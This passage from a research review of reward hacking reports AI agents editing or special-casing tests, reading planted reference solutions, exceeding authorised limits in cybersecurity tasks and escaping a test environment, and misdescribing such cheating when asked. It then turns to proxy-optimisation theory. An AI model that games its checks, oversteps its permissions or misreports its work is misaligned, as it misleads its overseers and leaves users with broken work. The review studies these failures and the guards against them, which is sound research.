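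GPT-5 cheated in 76 percent of software repair tasks with one changed answer, compared with 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 48 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39 percent for OpenAI's o3. On the puzzles, GPT-5 cheated in only 2.9 percent. Faced with contradictory tests, the Claude models mostly edited them, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that behaved differently when tested.

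The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated on the puzzles. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent under loose instructions to 1 percent under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85 to 33 percent. The loosest wording asked for a function that followed the specification and also passed all the tests, so calling every pass under it a cheat seems harsh. But both models stayed above 85 percent when the researchers dropped the demand to pass the tests. Stricter wording helped much less on software repairs, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 percent and Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50 percent.

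Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, honest performance recovered, but they could still write special rules for the answers they saw. Letting agents end a task by asking for human help lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though it helped Opus 4.1 much less. SAGE, the radiosurgery planner that failed the same goal ten times in a row, had no option to ask for help.

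### Cheating when an honest solution exists

ImpossibleBench measures what agents do when they cannot succeed honestly, so its cheating rates do not apply to ordinary work. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers tasks that the agent could in principle solve. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30 percent. The difference may be because the agent could see the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, although those tasks may also be harder.

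In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly. The program instead found and returned the answer that the grader had already computed. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it said no each time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, although such instructions had more effect on ImpossibleBench's puzzles.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested newer models on 89 command-line tasks. They placed a folder with the reference solution and the grading tests where the agent could find it, and software recorded whether the agent opened those files. The table gives the percentage of runs in which it did, under instructions that revealed more and more about the problem:

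| | No instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using an information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 17 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 23 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 25 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 60 | 52 | 7 | 16 |

The first column is hard to interpret because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them, and programmers normally open useful files they find. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. The second column is more realistic because a developer can forbid cheating in general but seldom knows every loophole. Under a general instruction not to cheat, each of the five models still opened the files in more than a tenth of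 runs.

Roth and colleagues also ran ImpossibleBench on all of these models except Gemini. The four models cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks, but on at most 2 percent of the tasks in a third benchmark, EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. A model's cheating rate on one kind of test therefore doesn't carry over to another.

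*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested nine models on 20 difficult repairs to large open-source projects. Gui removed later versions of the code and blocked the internet, so the models could not find the published fixes. Nearly every model still searched for them instead of working out its own, mostly on the harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was inspecting installed software, which Gui considers a normal part of that repair. Gui did not test any GPT models.

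Roth and colleagues also found more cheating on harder tasks, whereas agents on ImpossibleBench cheated more when the original task was easy. These findings may be compatible. An agent gains more by looking for a ready-made answer when it can't solve the task itself, but it can't trick a test in a complicated program without first understanding the program.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cybersecurity tasks that allowed them to attack a simulated system only within set limits. Every model tried to exceed those limits in some runs. The news site The Decoder reports rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. When AISI asked the models about these attempts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check.

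Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, meaning how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

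In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had gone outside a test environment to get the answers to a benchmark they were taking (Park and Newbold, 2026, *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*). The company then built a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope on difficult or impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. The improvement is large, but the test was modelled on a known incident, and the results on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie show that a model's score on one such test reveals little about its score on another.

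Gui argues that models learn to look for answers because some training environments accidentally contain them. The economist Daron Acemoglu suspects a similar cause, training on narrow metrics (*Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, 2026). Gui's explanation would explain why some models search for answers even when there are none to find. AISI found that cheating did not rise or fall consistently with capability, which also fits Gui's argument because it suggests that training methods matter. But none of these researchers trained otherwise identical models with and without leaked answers, so the cause remains uncertain.

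### What users report

Benchmarks do not measure how often people encounter this behaviour in their own work. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model labelled 217 of them (6.0 percent) as reward hacking and 45 (1.2 percent) as test tampering. The most common specific label was overeagerness, at 43.4 percent.

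The 6.0 percent is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. Nobody counted the sessions in which an agent behaved well, and most users never post about the ones in which it didn't. Reward hacking could also be underrepresented, because people report only what they notice. A deleted folder is obvious, but a special rule that satisfies one test may go unnoticed for months. Nobody verified the reports, but they are useful as examples of what can go wrong outside a laboratory.

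### An evaluator the agent could not edit

Mobile networks must set the power of each user's signal. More power improves that user's connection but interferes with others, and people near the edge of a mast's area usually suffer most. In *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control*, Khan, Bin Sediq and colleagues (2026) asked an LLM agent to design a neural network that sets these powers. The objective was the combined data rate of the worst-served users (the weakest quarter, for example), which is close to what the engineers wanted.

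The agent could edit only the program that defined and trained the neural network. A separate evaluator tested each design on the same simulated networks and compared it with giving everyone full power, which scored 1.000 by definition. The best known method scored 1.485. In every round, the system checked a digital fingerprint of the evaluator to confirm that nobody had changed it. The evaluator also applied a domain bound as a hard constraint. It did not score any design that took more than ten seconds, because a slow method would be useless in a real network.

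After 81 experiments in 26 hours, the agent's design scored 1.4775, or 99.5 percent of the best known result. Full power alone scores 1, so a fairer comparison is the improvement over full power, where the agent achieved 98.5 percent of the best known improvement. Its design completed the whole evaluation in about 2.5 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for the best known method. For the special case where only the weakest user counts, Khan and colleagues proved that the design gives the best possible allocation, whatever the neural network has learned.

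The radio agent had used the score to choose among designs, so the researchers retested its final design on newly simulated networks, and the result held. Some top results from ByteDance's chemistry search failed a similar check, but the radio agent's check was easier to pass because the new data came from the same simulator.

A simulator is still a proxy for a real network, and Khan and colleagues used no measurements from a real network. They also report only one search. A colleague who gave an agent similar instructions got a different design and a lower score, so the method may not reliably score this well.

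An experiment can still go wrong when the evaluator is protected. An engineer's account published by O'Reilly describes a similar search in which a code-tidying program changed one of the agent's settings every time the agent saved its file. The agent spent about four hours testing ideas with a setting it had not chosen. Each score was correct for the code that ran, but the agent's record of what it had tested was wrong.

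### Proofs that a machine checks

Mathematics has a stricter evaluator in proof assistants such as Lean, where a program checks that every step of a proof follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The Fourier transform, for example, splits a signal into its frequencies. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (December 2026) that OpenAI used AI in November 2026 to settle how many operations the transform needs, and Lean checked the proof. In the standard linear-circuit model, the best possible method takes about *n*√(log *n*) operations for *n* data points.

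Searching harder does not make a result less trustworthy when an exact checker such as Lean has accepted it. If a language model tries 30,000 proofs and Lean accepts one, the theorem is as certain as if the first attempt had succeeded. The only exception would be a bug in the checker, which a hard enough search might find. Reward models are less reliable under heavy search, because picking the best of 30,000 answers rather than a few makes it more likely that the model overrates the chosen answer.

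Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Any claim about all even prime numbers greater than 2 is true, because no such number exists. A careless definition can make a theorem empty in the same way, and Lean would accept it. Checking for this requires reading the definitions and the statement, which is usually far less work than checking a long proof.

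A correctly stated theorem can also miss what a user cares about. The Fourier result is about the number of operations in an abstract model. Such counts usually ignore constant factors and the time a computer spends moving data, so an engineer who wants a faster program would still have to write one and time it.

### Automated alignment researchers

Most goals have neither a formal statement nor a faithful simulator. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattering agreement with the user. Public benchmarks measure each behaviour, but only in a sample of situations.

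The agents proposed training methods, and a separate evaluator scored the trained models on three to five benchmarks per behaviour. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the model had achieved:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

It then combined the shares as a geometric mean, the *k*th root of the product of *k* numbers. A method with shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 gets an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't succeed while neglecting one benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

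The gains carried over to a benchmark that the agents did not know about, where the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The researchers used this benchmark to choose one method per behaviour for further testing. The chosen methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better than no training in nearly all comparisons in Petri, an automated audit that simulates difficult conversations. Petri is the strongest of these checks because the researchers did not use it to select anything.

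When agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise. Using several benchmarks reduced the gap but did not close it. In an extra run on flattering agreement, Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods. The winning method did at least as well on the benchmarks as methods from ordinary runs, but it did worse in Petri.

Monitoring software and a review by Claude found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposals, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One rerun, of a method that already worked well, reached the top three for its behaviour. None of the detected cheats was among the methods the researchers reported. A few agents also tried to disguise forbidden training data, so the low rate depends partly on how good the monitors were.

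Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure. The problem is worse where no benchmark exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither the agents nor people notice. The success on ten measurable behaviours does not refute that argument.

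### Coverage and access

An agent can exploit a score that covers only part of the goal, or one whose tests or answers it can access. ImpossibleBench separates these two problems by hiding the tests, which nearly eliminated cheating even though the tests were just as wrong. But the leap-year function that fails on 1900 would still pass its tests if they were hidden. To catch that error, the programmer needs a better sample of years or a proof that covers them all.

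The radio study and the alignment study both restricted access and used scores that covered more of the goal, so they can't show which precaution mattered more. Nobody has given the same agent the same task with a sampled score and then with an exact one. But the machine-checked proofs show that an intensive search can avoid invalid results when the score covers the whole stated goal. The stated goal may still differ from the intended one, and the simulator, if the search uses one, may be inaccurate. People write both before the search begins, so a specialist can inspect them first.

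## What the cases share and what theory proves

The last column of this table records whether researchers saw the result get worse as a search pushed harder on the same objective.

| Case | Objective | What it left out | Fault | Worse with more optimisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM agent's tobramycin model | Fit and other statistics | Known physiology | Omission, on data that could not fix the volume | Not tested |
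| Tobramycin model for children | Fit and drug exposure | Nothing that new patients revealed | None found | Not tested |
| Density functionals without rules | Error on known reactions | Physical laws | Omission | Not tested |
| Density functionals with rules | The same error, with penalties | Other kinds of reaction | Overfitting | Yes, between 400 and 800 rounds |
| Radiotherapy plans | Dose criteria | Doctors' unwritten wishes | Omission | No, with enough exact dose calculations |
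| Brain-fog classifier | Scores on about six positive notes | Patients unlike those six | Unstable search, overfitting | Yes, over seven rounds |
| "Best of breed" diagnosis | A separate score for each step | How the steps work together | Omission | Not tested |
| Chatbots with a learned reward | Predicted human preference | Accuracy on unfamiliar answers | Overfitting, omission | Yes, after an initial rise |
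| Insulin controller | Mainly the cost of insulin | Much of the patient's health | Omission | Yes, without a penalty |
| Coding agents | Tests passed | Behaviour that no test covers | Omission, interference | Not tested |
| Radio power control | Data rate in a simulator | Real networks | None found | No sign of it |
| Machine-checked proofs | Acceptance by the checker | Only what the statement omits | None | No |

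These cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often optimisation fails. Omission is the most common fault, in seven of the twelve rows, but it does not predict harm alone. For instance, searching harder on the radiotherapy criteria brought the plans closer to the experts'. In five rows, nobody varied the optimisation pressure. Mathematical results are useful here because each one has explicit assumptions under which a harder search helps or hurts.

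### The optimiser's curse

Random error in an objective can lead to disappointing results even if the objective omits nothing. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average.

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that compares the option with the highest estimate (the winner) with the truly best option (the champion). The winner is worth no more than the champion and its estimate is at least as high, so its overestimate is at least as large. The champion's estimate is right on average, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more. The errors need not be normally distributed or independent.

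Suppose a search scores 100 candidates. Their true values follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and so do the independent errors in their scores. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5. Each score is the sum of a true value and an error, so scores have a standard deviation of √2 and the winning score averages 2.5 × √2, or about 3.5. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so the winner's true value averages half its score, or about 1.8.

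| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

More searching widens the gap between score and true value, but it also raises the true value, so a widening gap does not prove harm.

Selecting the candidate with the best score works better here than picking one at random, but the winner may not beat the method already in use. If a hospital's present method has a true value of 2, a new method that wins with a score of 3.5 looks much better, although its true value is on average slightly lower.

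The curse is strongest when the options hardly differ. Smith and Winkler considered three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. When neighbouring options are 0.2 apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 42 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random pick, and is too high by 0.84 on average. When they are 3 apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 98 percent of the time and is too high by only 0.07 on average. The overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to* the article (2007), because the original figures were too low. A drug model with a flat valley resembles the case of closely spaced options, because very different volumes score almost equally well.

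Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. In the example with 100 candidates, this means halving every score, which corrects the expected values but doesn't change which candidate wins. The choice can change if some scores are more reliable than others. A candidate that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.5, while one that scores 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2. Ben-Haim points out that the probabilities this method needs are difficult to know.

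The curse fits the searches that used a validation set to choose chemical formulas or 20 consultations to choose prompts, but it does not explain why a result would keep getting worse.

### When errors have heavy tails

Extreme errors are very rare in a normal distribution but more common in a *heavy-tailed* one, where the probability of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that strong selection can produce almost no real improvement when errors are heavy-tailed.

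The theorem assumes that the error in a score is independent of the candidate's true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the required score rises, the average true value of the candidates that reach it falls back to that of a random candidate. A very high score requires either exceptional quality or a huge error, and huge errors are far more common than exceptional quality. They also occur about equally often among good and bad candidates, so selecting candidates with huge errors does not select for quality.

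For example, suppose that true values are standard normal as before, but every error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger *x* with probability 1/*x*². The table gives the average true value of the candidates above each score:

| Score above | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

Only about one candidate in a trillion scores above 10 when errors are normally distributed, but about one in a hundred does when they are heavy-tailed. In the heavy-tailed case, even a modest search will find candidates whose high scores come almost entirely from error.

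Heavy-tailed reward errors also defeat the KL penalty, which discourages a language model from moving far from its starting point. Suppose the reward overrates one answer in a million by more than 1,000 points. A model that gives such answers 1 percent of the time gains at least 10 points of reward on average, yet its KL divergence is about 0.08. If the reward overrates one answer in a trillion by more than a million points, giving such answers once in 100,000 times gains the same 10 points at a KL divergence below 0.0002. The penalty can be almost zero while the reward is arbitrarily high and the answers are no better. Both changes would score about 100 on the χ² measure that Laidlaw and colleagues use.

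Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On text written by a language model, the 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores were roughly normal. A targeted search for extreme scores reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. This suggests light-tailed errors, although the search could cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

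Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true value can grow without limit as the KL penalty weakens. OpenAI's measured reward curves nevertheless fell. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments were not independent of quality, and they give an example of how that could matter. True values are standard normal, and only mediocre candidates, with true values between −1 and 1, have errors. These errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, but the highest scores go to mediocre candidates with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of their average true value at 0. It should be 1, because the better mediocre candidates need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. With either limit, searching harder does not raise the average true value above the mediocre range.

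### Benign and harmful forms of Goodhart's law

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied errors that depend on the goal. They distinguish four outcomes of ever-stronger selection:

- *No Goodhart*: the score stays correlated with the goal among top scorers, and the goal reaches its maximum.
- *Benign*: the correlation fades, but the goal still reaches its maximum.
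- *Weak*: the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- *Strong*: the goal falls to its minimum.

If goal and error are jointly normal, each extra point of score brings

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

points of the goal, where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this gives the half point of the earlier example. That example is benign. Over all candidates the correlation between score and true value is 0.71, but among those above 10 it is only about 0.14. An engineer who checked only whether the score still ranked the top candidates correctly would be alarmed for no reason.

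Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps the formula positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the goal by a quarter of a point. The loss begins with the first step because the rate is constant in the normal case. When the goal first rises and then falls, as in the reward experiments, there must be some other explanation, such as heavy tails or a relationship that changes as the search moves.

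In their example of the strong form, the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the true value, with the worst candidates tending to have the largest errors. For a tail of 1/*x*², candidates that score above 20 have an average true value of about 0.0025, compared with 1 for a random candidate. If the errors were independent of the true value, the average would be close to 1. A lighter tail makes the average fall faster in this example, so the weight of the tail is not a reliable guide without knowing how error and true value are related.

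Earlier work, including *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had assumed independence and so emphasised the tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same classification to general-purpose AI and notes that optimisation remains useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error. This condition could hold in a search where a few candidates are far better than the rest.

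### Omitted qualities that share a resource

In the results so far, the gap between score and goal is an error term. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead models an objective that includes only some of the qualities people want. All the qualities, included or not, draw on a limited resource, such as money, time or screen space.

The first proof shows that if the search settles, every quality left out of the score ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the optimiser could improve the score by giving up a little of that quality and using the freed resource for a measured one.

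Their example is a website that recommends content. The total value is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no quality can fall below zero and that the site starts with high diversity and well-being:

| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Total value |
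|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The total first rises because the site had too little revenue and engagement. After the middle point, each further gain is smaller than the loss it causes. If the site had started with all four qualities at zero, the total would never have dropped on the way to 14.1. Whether an incomplete objective does harm therefore depends partly on how much of the omitted qualities was present at the start.

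Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that, under two assumptions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually drives the total value below any chosen level. The first assumption is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, when each further unit of a quality brings less benefit for the resources it uses. The second is that at least one quality the objective omits can fall far enough to allow such a loss.

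This applies to the insulin controller, which saved money by sacrificing health, and to the medical chatbots whose rubrics rewarded including information, since longer answers take more of the reader's attention. It applies less well to the 149-litre tobramycin volume, because the agent did not get a better fit by accepting a less plausible value.

Another possible remedy in the model is for the optimiser to keep every omitted quality constant. It can then only improve the total, but preserving qualities that nobody has listed is hard. A person can also change the objective regularly so that it always contains the qualities that currently add the most value per unit of resource. At the start of the example, those are revenue and engagement, which each add 0.5, compared with 0.07 for each of the other two. At the middle point all four add 0.1, so the person should stop the search. This method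 assumes that the optimiser wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react.

Wang and Huang (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Under five assumptions, including limited resources and an evaluation that cannot cover everything, any optimised agent puts too little effort into the qualities the evaluation misses. They also prove that coverage shrinks towards zero as an agent gets more tools, because the ways of combining tools multiply faster than evaluators can add checks. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. However, putting too little effort into one quality does not necessarily make the whole result worse. In the website example, the total value rose from 16 to 20 while diversity was already falling.

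### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A more cautious approach is to ask which proxies are safe no matter how the search proceeds. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies (rules for what to do in each situation) in the opposite order from the true reward.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a truly worse set of clean rooms above a better one.

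This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Suppose it cleans only the attic, on half of all days. The proxy and the true reward both average 0.5. If it instead cleans only the kitchen, every day, the proxy is 0 and the true reward is 1. The proxy therefore gives the worse policy the higher score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the available policies include every small variation in how often the agent takes each action, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. Any other unhackable proxy would have to give equal scores to some policies whose true rewards differ, and a slight change in the action probabilities can then make the proxy rank the worse policy higher. Limiting the search to policies with a nearly perfect proxy score does not help, because they still include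 small variations.

By contrast, they prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from this theorem, excluding lists where the policies differ in only one respect. It extends the theory to agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, such as a simulator. On large sets of policies, nearly any such model will rank some pair in the wrong order, and a safe model isn't guaranteed to exist even for a finite list. The paper proves that an agent can avoid ranking errors above a chosen size if it plans only a limited distance ahead.

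A proxy can be hackable even if no search hacks it. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition even counts as hackable the case of a dishwashing robot that could solve climate change but leave some plates dirty, although no robot would discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

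Weaker definitions of reward hacking allow more useful guarantees. Laidlaw and colleagues count a result as reward hacking only if it is worse than an existing policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy repaired by its method is not hackable under this definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes a more cautious training objective and shows that it is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty.

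### Where to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward can rise and then fall during optimisation, and derives a rule for stopping before it falls.

Optimising a proxy is like walking across a field with straight fences. The proxy points north, but the true goal lies 60 degrees to the right. Walking north still brings the walker closer to the goal. Then the walker meets a fence that runs north-west, and can only get further north by following it. The fence is 105 degrees away from the true direction, so every step along it takes the walker further from the goal. If the goal had been only 30 degrees to the right, following the fence would still have brought the walker slightly closer.

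In the mathematics, each point in the field represents how often a policy takes each action in each situation. The fences are the limits of what is possible, and each reward is a direction. Let *θ* be the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and true rewards. The walker should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin *θ* times its highest possible rate. Along the fence, the walker gains 0.71 of that highest rate, so it stops if *θ* is 60 degrees, where the threshold is 0.87, and continues if *θ* is 30 degrees, where the threshold is 0.5.

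Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial tasks, such as moving around a grid, with proxies at various angles from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. When given the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the task. This happens because the rule guards against the worst possible direction. If the true goal had been 60 degrees to the *left* of north, the walker should have followed the fence.

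The researchers generated the tasks and rewards at random, so the 19.3 percent figure is not an estimate for chatbots or drug models. Applying the rule also requires an upper limit on the angle, which Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating from a sample of expert judgements. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

### How much the theorems prove

Several of these theorems concern optimisation without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser runs forever, and Kwa and colleagues let the required score rise indefinitely. Real searches end, sometimes after only nine model fits, so a decline that begins after 200 billion answers per question doesn't matter in practice. But a decline can begin earlier, as in the heavy-tailed example, where candidates scoring above 5 were already worse on average than those scoring above 3.

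In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known reward hacking is harmless and argue that limited ability is one reason. For example, an agent that changed a power grid's software at random would probably not get any changes accepted. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's ability by the right amount avoids this and gives valuable results. Their theorem assumes an agent that finds the best possible policy for its objective in a world it fully understands, which no current system does. If they are right, though, past success with weaker optimisers is poor evidence about stronger ones.

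Skalse and colleagues' theorem is weak in a different way because it concerns only whether a badly ranked pair of policies exists. A search may never encounter that pair, or the difference between the two policies may be too small to matter. But optimisers move towards high scores, where overrated policies are, rather than sampling policies at random.

Many proxies work well in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that the known mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful or imply that stronger optimisation always reduces performance. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking. The theorems are compatible with both observations, because they rule out a general guarantee that proxies are safe but do not imply that every proxy fails.

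### Conditions for harm

Across these results, a harder search makes things worse when raising the score through error or neglect is easier than raising it through real improvement, and when the search goes far enough for this to matter. If error and improvement are equally easy, as in the example with 100 candidates, the score exaggerates but the result still improves. More specific conditions indicate which situation applies:

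| | Harm is unlikely if | Harm is likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Size of errors | They are small compared with real differences between candidates | They hide those differences, or a few are enormous |
| Errors and quality | They are unrelated, and extreme errors are rare | Worse results tend to have larger errors |
| Omitted qualities | They improve with the score, or a constraint protects them | They compete with measured qualities and have far to fall |
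| Reach of the search | It stays among results like those on which people checked the score | It reaches unfamiliar results |

Machine-checked proofs fully meet the first condition, since the checker makes no errors about the formal statement. The insulin controller's score left out a quality that could get much worse. The chatbots produced answers unlike those that people had compared, and the brain-fog scores came from so few patients that chance hid the real differences between prompts.

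The conditions also suggest that a longer search would not necessarily have made the tobramycin result steadily worse. The samples could not determine the volume, so the search could have returned 15 litres or 300.

An analyst can check most of these conditions before a search begins. A specialist can list the qualities that compete with the score, and repeated measurements show how large the score's ordinary errors are. Rare, enormous errors are harder to find because a sample of ordinary results seldom contains any. To look for them, the analyst can run a short search and measure the true quality of the highest-scoring results directly.

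## How well domain bounds, external validation and human review work

A specialist can rule out implausible results in advance, test the finished result on new data, or inspect it before anyone uses it. Many teams use at least one of these guards, but few have measured whether it helps, because that requires a control, meaning the same search or decision without the guard. The table lists guards that researchers have compared with a control, starting with the best supported.

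| Guard | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a search only which changes it accepted, with a rising standard of evidence | Keeping whatever scores best | False improvements fell from as much as 20.7 percent of accepted changes to none |
| Hiding the tests from coding agents | Visible tests | Cheating almost disappeared, but honest performance also fell |
| Plausibility penalties on simulated drug data | A standard criterion alone | The search chose the true model in 71 percent of datasets instead of 29 percent |
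| Cautious ensembles of reward models | A single reward model | The gold score stopped declining, though errors that all members share remained |
| Physical rules in the chemistry search | The same search without rules | The best functionals broke at most one rule instead of three or four |

The physical rules come last because Duston and colleagues appear to have run only one search per setting, and because a penalty for breaking a rule will almost inevitably reduce violations of that rule. The guards at the top have better support because researchers tested them in many trials and measured success separately from the guard.

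The effect of some other guards is unknown because nobody ran the same system without them. Examples are the critic agent in Maniscalco and colleagues' radiotherapy platform and the exposure penalty in the tobramycin model for children. The effect of having doctors approve radiotherapy plans is also unclear, because nobody knows what the plans they rejected would have done to patients.

The evidence is weakest for safeguards that have only been proposed, such as Kwack and colleagues' 30-litre limit. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather, 2026) also proposes judging medical agents on their reasoning, safety and use of resources as well as their final answers.

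### What a domain bound can miss

A bound catches only faults that somebody foresaw. For example, the constraints on the functional r2SCAN+ did not cover the spacing of atoms in crystals, and its errors in predicting that spacing more than doubled.

A result can also satisfy a rule's wording without serving its purpose. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models speed up programs for a graphics chip. The instructions required every program to work for any valid setting, such as any input size. The search measured speed on a few settings and kept each change that raised the score. Gallego then tested the winning programs on a setting the search had never measured.

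Of 53 programs that were at least 5 percent faster on the measured settings, 16 did not keep that gain on a new setting. Nine of the 16 had a code path tuned to the measured settings, while their handling of other settings had been neglected. One by Claude Opus 4.7 ran 8.1 times as fast as the original program on the measured settings but 10 percent slower on the new one. It still obeyed the rule because it accepted every setting. A program by Gemini 3.1 Pro ran 36.5 times as fast but gave wrong answers on the new setting. Two of the failures were harmless because the chip was already near its maximum speed.

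A wrong bound excludes good results. The functional GAS22 slightly violates an exact physical rule but had the lowest test error in its group, so strictly enforcing that rule would have excluded it. A Go program that followed the conventions of 2016 could not have played Move 37.

### Hard limit, penalty or prior

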